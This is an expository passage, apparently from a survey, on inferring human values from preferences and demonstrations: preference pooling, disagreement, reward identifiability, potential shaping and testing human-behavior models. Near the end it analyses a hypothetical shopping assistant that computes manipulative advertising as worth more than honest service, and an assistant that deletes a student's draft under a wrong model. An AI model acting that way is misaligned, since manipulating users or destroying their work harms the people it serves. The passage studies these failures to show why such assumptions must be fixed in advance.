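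Shirali and colleagues also describe how pooling can favor an answer that nobody likes much. In one example, a third of judges value a long summary at 4 points and a short one at 0, another third do the reverse, and the last third value both at 0. Everyone values a medium summary at 1. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 points, but the medium one wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons with each of them, so it gets the highest fitted reward.

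Judges who understand the system can also exploit it. If the 51 percent who favor A falsely report that they prefer C to B, A comes first with a total of 1.02, ahead of C with 1.00 and B with 0.98.

### Error, lasting differences and circular preferences

When judges split evenly between two answers, all of them may be guessing, or half may firmly prefer one and half the other. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) add the possibility that the judges have no preference and pick only because the form requires an answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall split.

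Asking the same judge the same question twice separates some of these cases. A judge who is guessing or has no preference gives a different answer half the time, while one with a firm preference never does. In general, the rate at which two judges disagree, minus the rate at which one judge disagrees with their own earlier answer, measures the lasting differences between judges. A "no preference" button then separates judges who are indifferent from those who are guessing.

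These results assume that a judge's repeated answers are independent, so a judge who remembers their first answer will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. A lasting difference between judges may also come from a mistake that one of them keeps making, like the habits in Laidlaw and Dragan's work.

Annotators' inconsistency does not always average out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that it was skewed in particular directions in two RLHF datasets. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful.

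A designer needs comparisons among at least three options to detect circular preferences. Suppose a judge picks the more accurate of two answers, or the shorter one if their accuracy is close. Answer A is slightly more accurate than B, and B is slightly more accurate than C, but A is the longest and C the shortest. The judge prefers B to A and C to B because they are shorter, yet prefers A to C because the difference in their accuracy is too large to count as close.

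Majorities can run in a circle even if no judge's preferences do. If three equal groups rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds of judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. But a consistent ranking can include at most two of these three preferences, so any mix of consistent rankings satisfies

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The sum for the three groups is exactly 2. If a sum is higher than 2 by more than chance can explain, some judges' own preferences are circular at least some of the time. A lower sum does not rule out circular preferences. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same inequality to one person's repeated choices, since a person's ranking can change over time just as rankings differ between people.

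Circular preferences are easy to overdiagnose. In one experiment, 30 people chose between pairs of lotteries, 20 times per pair, and the researchers classified 18 of them as having circular preferences. *Commentary: “Neural signatures of intransitive preferences”* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) reanalyzed the data with explicit models of error and change. Eight people best fit a fixed ranking with errors, and six best fit a consistent ranking that shifted over time. Only seven best fit a model that allows circular preferences, and the results for the other nine were unclear. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also reports that circular choices are relatively scarce.

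| Cause of disagreement | Same judge, same pair, asked again | Same judge, three linked pairs, asked repeatedly | With a "no preference" button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The answer often changes | Circles appear and disappear | Judges rarely use it |
| Lasting differences | The answer stays the same | Each judge has a stable ranking, but rankings differ | Judges rarely use it |
| Circular preferences | The answer stays the same | The same circle returns | Judges rarely use it |
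| No preference | The answer often changes | Circles appear and disappear | Judges often use it |

A designer with only pooled data can at least check whether any single Bradley–Terry reward fits. Under such a reward, the log odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A add up to zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a measure based on these three-way comparisons that is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry reward fits. The measure can detect a bad fit even when the majority preferences do not form a cycle. For example, if 60 percent of judges prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer B to C, a Bradley–Terry reward fits only if about 69 percent prefer A to C. A failed check does not show what caused the bad fit.

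### Finding hidden types of judge

If lasting differences are the cause, a designer may want to identify the types of judge. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that this can be impossible when each judge compares only one pair, however many judges there are.

In a simple example, judges compare a short, a medium and a long answer. For half of them, each step up in length adds 2 points to an answer's value, and for the other half it subtracts 2. At β = 1, the judges split evenly on every pair, as they would if they were all guessing. If each judge instead picks a favorite from all three, 44 percent pick the short answer, 44 percent the long one and only 12 percent the medium one, whereas guessing would give each answer a third.

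Chidambaram and colleagues take the positive half of their result from a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012. With unlimited judges who follow the Boltzmann rule, one choice from each is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences under these conditions:

- Each judge chooses from at least three options. Naming a favorite is enough, without ranking the rest.
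- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and judges differ only in their weights.
- The options vary enough in all the features to separate their effects.
- The judges' weights are unrelated to the options they see.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages to determine its shape.

A designer can estimate each judge's weights separately from pairwise comparisons if each judge compares many varied pairs and the data include who made each choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* therefore goes too far in describing rankings of three or more answers as necessary. However, the number of pairs must grow with the number of weights, which makes separate estimation impractical for a large reward model.

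Anonymous pairwise comparisons can also be enough if the designer knows that there are only two types. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if each type follows its own Bradley–Terry model over the same five or more options, the pairwise shares almost always determine both types. An exception is when the two types are exact opposites in equal numbers, as in the length example. Full rankings can reveal more types. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), rankings of six options almost always identify two types, and rankings of ten options identify up to 24.

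Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. For the two opposite personalities, models trained on three-way choices predicted preferences with 58 percent accuracy, compared with 52 and 55 percent for models trained on two-way choices. For the third, three-way choices lowered accuracy from 65 to 63 percent. Models trained with the users' true personalities known reached 71 to 77 percent, so personalities can be hard to infer even when they are identifiable in theory.

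### Replacing the single score

The remedies differ in the data they need and in what they would do with the 51–49 example.

| Model | Extra data needed | Result in the 51–49 example |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry reward | None | B |
| Distribution of scores for each answer | None | A by average score, B by worst plausible score |
| Mixture of judge types | Several choices per judge, or three-way choices | A for one type, B for the other |
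| Personal rewards | Many choices from each person | A for 51 percent, B for 49 percent |
| General preference model | None | A |

**Distributions.** Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, answer A has a mean score μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model can match the 51–49 data almost exactly by giving A a slightly higher mean than B and a much wider spread.

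One test of the approach used chatbot comparisons that mixed two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, without recording which one applied. The visible text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77 percent for harmlessness alone, but only 53 percent for the mixture. The method had therefore detected that information was missing.

They also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of these prompts. A distributional model that judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores did so for 13 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. When the same model used average scores, it preferred the harmful answer for 32 percent, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range. A wide range can indicate that judges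 disagree, but it doesn't show who disagrees or why, and random error can widen it too.

**Mixtures.** Chidambaram and colleagues train one language model per type of judge. They estimate the probability that each judge belongs to each type from how well each model predicts that judge's choices. They then retrain every model, giving more weight to the judges who probably belong to its type, and repeat both steps. For cases where a user's type is unknown, they also train a single model to keep the worst-off type's loss small. On simulated users from four countries, that loss was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training on the pooled data.

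**Personal rewards.** Fitting a separate reward for each person avoids assigning people to types, but it needs enough data from everyone and takes more compute and storage. Shirali and colleagues show that even a little information about who made which choice helps. If each comparison is paired with another by the same person, a developer can bring the pooled fit closer to the average reward.

**General preference models** predict the probability that people prefer one answer to another without giving either a score. They can therefore represent cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward function can match the majority's preference on every pair if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that if at least three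 judges rank the answers partly at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. This second result counts a cycle among three nearly identical answers the same as one among very different answers, so it does not show how much harm the cycles do.

When there is no score to maximize, developers can use Nash learning, in which two language models compete to produce the answer people prefer. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the best strategy is to vary the answers. With the three equal groups above, each answer would appear a third of the time. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only if no answer beats all the others. In the 51–49 example, A wins every comparison by a narrow margin, so Nash learning always gives the answer that 49 percent of judges rank last.

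General preference models are also slower to use. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation needed to rank answers with early pairwise models grows with the square of the number of answers. Scoring every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 comparisons, whereas a reward model needs only 100 scores.

### The case for one score

A chatbot that doesn't know who is asking has to serve everyone with one policy, and developers may not want answers to some questions, such as those about facts or safety, to depend on the user's tastes. In both cases, someone must still decide how to combine the types' preferences. Shirali and colleagues argue for maximizing the average reward across types. Choices between answers don't determine the overall level of each type's rewards. Adding a constant to one type's rewards can change which answer is best under a rule such as "maximize the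 lowest reward", but it doesn't change how the answers rank by average reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking as the average when the variation around each answer's average is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition is plausible when judges differ in small, unrelated ways. It fails in the grant example, where one answer matters far more to some people than to others.

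*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps a Bradley–Terry reward as a smooth approximation to preference data that is known to be partly circular (A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). It corrects or gives less weight to labels that form such cycles and contradict a reward model trained to match human judgments. Its mix of human and AI labeling agreed with human judgments 84 percent of the time on subjective questions, compared with 76 percent for human annotation alone. Adjusting circular labels is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it can erase a minority's view if the cycle comes from groups with different values.

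A developer who keeps a single score for all judges can check how much the pooling matters by refitting the reward with different weights on the sampled answers. If the top answer changes, it depends on those weights as well as on the judges' preferences, and the developer needs repeated judgments or three-way choices to find out why.

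## Checking what unlimited data could determine

More data can resolve some uncertainty about a person's values, but not all of it. A designer can identify what would remain by assuming that the likelihood is exactly right and the data are unlimited, then working out which reward functions are still possible. For example, anonymous comparisons can fail to reveal hidden types of judge, however many comparisons are collected.

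In the simpler rug example, let x be the penalty for each rug square. With the numbers used earlier, the detour earns 7 points and the direct walk earns 8 − 2x, so a person who makes no errors takes the detour whenever x is above 0.5. Penalties of 1 and 3 therefore lead to the same walk every time. The difference doesn't matter if a robot will only ever choose between those two paths. But if a new bookcase lengthens the detour to twelve steps, the detour earns 4 points. A robot that learned a penalty of 1 will then cross the rug, and one that learned a penalty of 3 will go around it.

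Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the data that a person with those values would produce. This sorts all reward functions into groups whose members produce identical data. A system that fits the data perfectly can end up with any reward in the true one's group. The intended use is a second function, g, such as the best behavior in a particular environment. The data are good enough for that use if, for every pair of rewards,

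f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A designer can run this test before collecting any data, because the likelihood determines f. The table gives the results for a single environment, assuming the designer knows its transition probabilities, discount factor and β. It leaves out changes to the reward of steps that can't occur.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to find the best behavior in that environment? |
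|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy demonstrations | The same | Yes |
| Noisy (Boltzmann) comparisons of segments of any length | None | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states | Yes |
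| Noiseless comparisons of segments | Rescaling, and in some tasks many other changes that keep the order of rewards | Not always, if outcomes are random |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least rescaling and the shaping two rows up; nobody has worked out the full list | Not always, if outcomes are random |

The first row assumes that the person takes each of the actions tied for best at least some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, since it makes all actions equally good. The table also shows that some sources are not worth combining if data is unlimited. Unlimited noisy comparisons of complete trajectories already reveal everything that Boltzmann-rational demonstrations from the same starting states would, so adding demonstrations could only speed up learning.

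### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state s. Then add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the kitchen has a potential of 0 and the garden has a potential of 10. Going out to the garden gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points, and coming back loses 10. The loss comes one step later, so discounting shrinks it to 9, and the round trip adds nothing.

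Over n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving a total change of γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first term approaches zero as n grows, so every endless trajectory from the same state changes by the same amount. The comparison between actions in that state is therefore unaffected.

To see the effect on a whole reward function, suppose a person in a hot kitchen loses 1 point for each step that starts there and no points for steps that start in the garden. The left door leads to the garden, where the person stays. The right door leads around a corner and back into the kitchen.

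| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the left door | −1 | 8 |
| Taking the right door | −1 | −1 |
| Each step in the garden | 0 | −1 |
| Long-run value of the left door | −1 | −1 |
| Long-run value of the right door | −1.9 | −1.9 |

At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes the left door 71 percent of the time under either reward. A robot that optimizes the shaped reward in this house will also behave perfectly. But an auditor who reads the shaped reward to find out what the person values will conclude that the person loves going through the left door and mildly dislikes the garden, when the person only wants to get out of the heat.

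Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much freedom remains. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so behavior supplies only n(k − 1) numbers, which leaves n free, one per state. For the causal entropy planner, they prove that whatever long-run value v(s) one assigns to each state, exactly one reward fits:

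r(s, a) = α log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Setting every v(s) to zero makes the reward equal to α times the log of how often the person takes the action. Rawat and Rust use this reward as a warning because it reproduces the behavior perfectly but implies that the person wants each action for its own sake, whatever it leads to.

### How errors reveal the size of a preference

Noisy comparisons of segments do best in the table because the rate of errors shows how far apart two rewards are. If a judge compares a single step with an empty segment in which nothing happens, and prefers the step with probability P, its reward is

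r = (1/β) log[P / (1 − P)]

Real studies rarely include such a comparison. If all the segments have the same length, adding a constant to every step still changes nothing, as in the delivery study.

As the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble showed, noiseless comparisons can't always settle whether a gamble is worth taking. Skalse and colleagues caution that noisy comparisons escape this limit only because Boltzmann errors become rarer in a known way as the gap in value between the options grows, and many other kinds of error don't do this. For example, if a judge misclicks equally often regardless of the gap, their choices reveal nothing about its size.

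Even two similar error models can lead to different decisions. Suppose a judge prefers B to A in 69 percent of comparisons, and C to B in 99.9 percent. The difference in value between B and C is then 8.6 times the difference between A and B under the Boltzmann rule, but 6.2 times if the errors follow a normal distribution. A robot can either deliver B for certain or take a gamble that yields C with a 12 percent chance and A otherwise. The gamble is worth taking under the Boltzmann rule, which requires a chance above 10.4 percent, but not under the normal model, which requires one above 13.8 percent. Comparing A with C directly could in principle show which model is right, but it would require distinguishing an error rate of about 4.5 in 10,000 from one of about 1.7 in 10,000.

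Asking people to choose between lotteries avoids this reliance on the error model. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between lotteries over complete trajectories determine as much as noisy comparisons of those trajectories do, except for the overall scale. But the designer then has to assume that people weigh probabilities correctly, which is also doubtful.

### Rewards that fail in a new environment

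Suppose the robot moves to a second house, where the right door leads to the garden and the left door leads back to the kitchen. If the designer attached the shaped reward to states and actions, the left door still earns 8 points each time. Taking it repeatedly earns a discounted total of 80, while the right door appears to be worth −10, so the robot circles through the kitchen forever. This loses 10 points of true reward, compared with 1 for the best plan.

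This result doesn't contradict Ng and colleagues' proof that potential shaping keeps the same best actions in every environment, because the added term in their proof depends on where a step leads. In the second house, the 9-point bonus would therefore move to the right door, whereas it stays with the left door in a reward that depends only on the state and action. The proof also requires the discount factor to stay the same. If it changed to 0.5, the round trip to the garden would gain 9 − 5 = 4 points.

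If the reward can depend on the next state, even unlimited demonstrations leave it ambiguous in another way. Suppose a path is so slippery that a walker falls half the time. Arriving upright is worth 5 points and falling is worth −5, so the average is zero. A reward with the two numbers swapped has the same average and therefore fits the walker's choices equally well. On an icier path where people fall 90 percent of the time, the true average is −4, but the swapped reward gives +4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose transition probabilities change, some reward that fits the old demonstrations can give that action any chosen average in the new environment.

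That theorem describes which rewards are possible, not which one a system will learn. A system biased toward small reward values would assign zero to both outcomes, which is still wrong on the icier path, but less wrong. Comparisons of trajectories don't have this weakness, because the judge sees whether the walker fell.

The problem also arises outside contrived examples. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk from an expert. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a method whose reward was tied to the original body failed completely. Another method, which learned a separate shaping term, recovered a reward that the ant could use to learn to crawl.

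The guarantee for the second method requires that the reward depend only on the state and that each action have one possible outcome. Two states are linked if a person could reach either of them in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues show that, under these conditions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of such links connect all the states. The kitchen and the garden pass this test. But a state-only reward can't represent a person who avoids the left door because it squeaks, so the assumption removes the ambiguity by ruling out some real preferences.

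### Watching people in more than one environment

Observing the person in the second house would show that the shaped reward is wrong. The person still takes the door to the garden 71 percent of the time, but the shaped reward predicts they almost never will.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh separate ambiguity that an experimenter can remove by choosing the environments from ambiguity that always remains, such as rescaling every reward. Assuming optimal behavior, they show that a small number of environments is enough to remove the first kind if the experimenter can build any environment. If the choice is limited, picking the most revealing environment each time reveals nearly as much as the best possible selection of the same number of environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) sets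 a more ambitious goal, requiring the system to do well on new tasks instead of only copying good behavior in tasks it has seen.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing people who follow the causal entropy planner in two environments can be enough to determine their reward up to a constant. Each environment leaves one free number per state, but both must yield the same reward for every state and action. With n states and k actions, that gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. These equations are sufficient if the environments differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors. Repainting the doors would not help, because it changes neither of these. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two and three environments, including the case where two people share a reward and an environment but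 discount the future differently.

With finite data, how much the environments differ also matters. Suppose that in the second house each door leads to the usual place 99 percent of the time and to the other place 1 percent of the time. The true reward then predicts the left door in 70.9 percent of choices, and the shaped reward predicts it in 72.9 percent. The two rewards are distinguishable in principle, but telling them apart would take thousands of observations. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated behavior become large errors in the reward.

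A deadline can sometimes replace a second environment. If the person has to leave the house after a known number of steps and doesn't mind where they are when they leave, only the immediate reward counts on the last step. Under the true reward, the person then takes each door half the time, while the shaped reward predicts the left door almost every time. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behavior at different distances from a deadline identifies the whole reward up to a constant. The reward must not change over time, and the designer must know what the final state is worth to the person.

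Villin and colleagues study how to choose among a fixed set of environments when demonstrations are hard to collect. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. They measure how informative an environment is by how much the best behavior there would change if the reward changed slightly. This measure is zero when the reward changes only by potential shaping, so more demonstrations in that environment can't help distinguish such rewards. Their system first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then always requests demonstrations in the environment that would reveal the most about what is still uncertain.

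They prove that after n rounds, the worst performance loss across the set is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many environments the set contains. This guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In an environment outside the set, some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations are added. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

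All these methods also assume that people understand each environment. Someone who hasn't noticed that the doors lead to different places will keep taking the left one, as the shaped reward predicts. A designer working with human demonstrators should therefore let them practice and discard their first attempts. Otherwise, data from the second environment may support the wrong reward.

### Anchors in economics

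Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, their term for models of sequential decisions like those of the causal entropy planner. As Rawat and Rust explain, choice probabilities reveal only differences between the long-run values of actions. With the noise scale set to 1,

log[P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Analysts usually solve this by choosing an anchor action and fixing its reward in every state in advance. This supplies the one missing number per state, so the data then determine the remaining rewards. For example, researchers studying people who read serialized fiction set the reward for quitting to zero.

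A small error in an anchor can cause a much larger error in another inferred reward. Suppose an analyst of the first house assumes that going back into the kitchen is worth 0 when it is really worth −1, and correctly sets the garden to 0. The only reward for the left door that fits the person's behavior is then 9 instead of −1. This is potential shaping with a potential of −10 in the kitchen and 0 in the garden. The analyst's one-point mistake recurs at every future step in the kitchen, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it adds up to ten points. The model still fits perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from that house's data.

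Some predictions are safe even with a wrongly anchored reward. Suppose a designer wants to predict how people would respond to a 2-point penalty on the left door. After 2 is subtracted from that door's reward, the true and wrongly anchored rewards still differ only by potential shaping, so both predict the same response. Swapping the doors instead changes the transition probabilities, and the two predictions differ. Rawat and Rust cite research that identifies broader classes of safe predictions. A designer who can't identify the reward can still check whether the planned use belongs to one of these classes.

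Economists also usually assume that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match reality. If beliefs are unknown too, choices alone can't separate them from rewards. When the reward is known, researchers can infer beliefs from choices. One study inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that they want to win the game.

### When the planner is unknown too

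Everything so far assumes that the designer knows how the person turns values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption but suppose that an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, by the theorem described earlier, every reward function R can be paired with some planner p that produces the person's behavior π, so that p(R) = π.

Suppose the person always takes the door to the garden, in both houses. These pairs of planner and reward all fit:

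| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the best plan | −1 for each step in the kitchen |
| Finds the worst plan | +1 for each step in the kitchen |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows fixed habits and ignores the reward | 0 for everything |

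The second row describes a person who wants to be in the kitchen but avoids it as effectively as possible. Observing more environments can't rule out this pair, because minimizing the reversed reward and maximizing the original are the same task in any house. For the next two rows, a reward of 1 for "the left door" fails in the second house, so the reward has to specify both the house and the door. The observer can easily write such a reward because they already know the behavior in both houses.

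A machine built to help could therefore do badly whatever plan it follows. For any plan, the shortfall from the best plan under R and the shortfall from the best plan under the reversed reward add up to the difference in value between the best and worst plans under R, so at least one of the shortfalls must be half that difference or more. In the kitchen, the best plan is worth −1 and the worst −10, so every plan falls at least 4.5 points short under one of the two rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals.

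Their argument that preferring simple explanations doesn't help depends on the programming language. They prove that the last three pairs in the table are close to the shortest possible description of the behavior if the language can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign and picking the action with the highest reward. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than these three.

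Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing out that a realistic planner has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include such details. People from different cultures also explain the same behavior differently, which they say suggests that behavior alone isn't enough to determine the explanation. These arguments are reasonable, but the practical point doesn't depend on them. The perverse pair is about as short as the sensible one, so a preference for short descriptions can't establish whether the person likes or hates the kitchen.

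### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out learning values from behavior with no assumptions about the planner, but it leaves open how large those assumptions must be. Under the Boltzmann rule, for example, β = 1 with reward r predicts the same choices as β = −1 with reward −r. Requiring β to be positive excludes the second explanation, in which a perverse person favors options with lower reward. Almost everyone would accept that requirement, although observing behavior could not establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will suffice.

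The result also does not apply when a designer considers only a short list of plausible planners, as Evans and colleagues do. The risk then is that the list omits the way the person really plans.

Tasks with a known reward, like those in which Ghosal and colleagues fitted β, provide evidence about the planner, but only if people plan the same way when they pursue their own goals. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the theorem either, because speaking is also behavior. The same answers could come from someone who describes the opposite of what they want, so the designer has to assume some degree of honesty.

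Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show how evidence beyond behavior can help reveal how a person decides. Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She stays in. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. Staying in fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the observer knows what each variable in the code stands for, and the equivalent is much harder to work out for a human brain.

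The theorem also applies to behavior that the machine causes. Suppose a shopping assistant can show manipulative advertisements that make a user buy things. Everything the user does would fit both the explanation that the user rationally wants those things and the explanation that the advertisements overrode the user's judgment.

An assistant that gives the first explanation even a small probability may have a reason to manipulate. Suppose serving the user's original wishes without advertisements is worth 10 points under either explanation. With advertisements, the purchases are worth 100 points if the user really wants them and 8 if not. If the assistant gives the first explanation a probability of 5 percent, manipulation has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6 points, which is more than 10, so the assistant chooses it. Watching more purchases can't correct the 5 percent. The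 designer has to decide in advance which kinds of influence count as overriding a person's judgment and build that decision into the likelihood.

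## Testing the likelihood on human behavior

A designer can check a likelihood against what people do. The data for this check must not be used to choose or fit the model.

### A testing procedure

The designer should set aside whole people and whole tasks for testing. If the designer sets aside randomly chosen decisions instead, each person's habits appear in both the training and test data, and a model can score well by memorizing them. Held-out people represent new users and held-out tasks represent new situations, but neither covers cases unlike anything in the study. For example, researchers made Centaur by further training a language model on records of psychology experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that this training improved the model's predictions of people even on new tasks. But in *Reasoning under uncertainty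 in humans and language models* (2026), which tested how people and models gather and use evidence, Centaur models performed near chance and behaved quite unlike people.

The next step is to compute the average loss (−log of each choice's probability) on the held-out choices and compare it with simple baselines. Useful baselines are random guessing (a loss of 0.693 for two options), the overall share of people who pick each option, and the Boltzmann rule with a fitted β. A flexible network trained only to predict choices is also a useful comparison, because if it does much better than the likelihood, the likelihood is missing a pattern in the choices.

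The designer also needs to know the lowest possible loss, which requires asking people the same question more than once. If people take the better of two routes 70 percent of the time, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.611. Without this minimum, it is hard to tell whether a loss of 0.57 for Knox and colleagues' regret model is good.

A model is calibrated if people make the choices it rates at 90 percent about 90 percent of the time. If a model gives the better route a probability of 95 percent but people take it 70 percent of the time, the model correctly predicts the more common choice, but its loss is 0.935, worse than guessing. Lowering β would fix this overconfidence. Binz and colleagues used accuracy to distinguish overconfidence from deeper faults, since overconfidence alone doesn't change which choice a model rates most likely. Calibration alone proves little, though, because a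 model that ignores the routes and always predicts the overall share is perfectly calibrated but contains no information about values.

Errors may also follow a pattern. To look for one, the designer can sort the errors by factors the model leaves out, such as an option's position on the screen, the length of an answer, or the person's previous choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues plotted people's judgments of pairs of driving clips by the difference in partial return and by how much each clip improved the van's prospects. When the difference in partial return was the same, people favored the clip that improved the van's prospects more. A partial-return model can't produce that pattern with any value of β. This test misses patterns in anything the designer didn't record or think to sort by.

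In the last test, researchers tell participants the reward for a task. The designer then infers the reward from their behavior as if it were unknown and compares it with the true one. This is the only one of these tests that checks values directly, but it covers only people who understand and adopt the assigned reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped 19 of 49 participants from one experiment and 33 of 60 from another for poor comprehension or inattention, and a likelihood that fits the remaining participants may not fit people who are confused.

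The other tests can't replace this one, because two likelihoods may predict behavior equally well but imply different values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student may have underestimated the work. The same behavior could also fit a model in which the student overvalues immediate rewards and enjoys writing at night. An assistant using that model might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy rewriting it.

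### Writing in known biases

A designer whose model fails can add a documented bias to it. People often take long shots at a gain but turn down gambles with moderate odds, a pattern the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. Suppose someone pays $15 for a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000, then takes a sure $400 over a 50 percent chance of $1,000. The ticket is worth $10 on average and the second gamble $500, so both choices lose money on average. A system that explains the ticket by a love of gambling will mispredict the second choice. If the likelihood instead assumes that people treat 1 percent as 2 percent and 50 percent as 38 percent, the ticket seems worth $20 and the gamble $380, so both choices fit a person who just wants money.

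Chan and colleagues found that a bias can even make values easier to infer if the model includes it. But the designer has to know which bias is at work, and Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks because they use task-specific rules of thumb. The designer also has to decide whether the apparent bias is a mistake. A person may buy a lottery ticket because they enjoy a week of daydreaming, and a model that explains the purchase with adjusted probabilities would miss that.

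### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner so that they would not have to choose a bias. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns the probability of each action. Its structure imitates step-by-step planning, but training determines the details. To reproduce a person's behavior, one can adjust the network while holding the rewards fixed, or adjust the rewards while holding the network fixed.

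Because of the theorem on unknown planners, this needs further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and they add one of two others:

- In the first version, the designer knows the reward in some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the system then searches for the rewards that explain behavior in the rest.
- In the second version, no rewards are known but people are close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner. The system uses it to estimate the rewards, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

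They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in 14-by-14 grids, with 8,000 demonstrations per experiment. The demonstrators included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and noisy versions of each. A robot that optimized the inferred rewards earned on average 89.5 percent of the possible reward with the first version and 86.4 percent with the second. It earned 79.7 percent when the same network was trained on the assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational, and 67.0 percent when the assumption was that people act optimally.

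That comparison favors learning, but all four methods relied on a network that plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behavior, the exact planner beat both learned planners for every demonstrator without noise, including the biased ones. They conclude that approximate planning hurts performance more than learning the bias helps. Their full results are more mixed, because the exact planner earned under 9 percent with some noisy demonstrators and 71.9 percent on average. They report no results for an exact planner designed for noisy demonstrators, which would have been a fairer comparison.

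Their results also show how badly prediction can mislead. The table covers an optimal demonstrator. The researchers measured accuracy in new grids with the same rewards but different wall positions. Random guessing among the five possible actions would be right 20 percent of the time.

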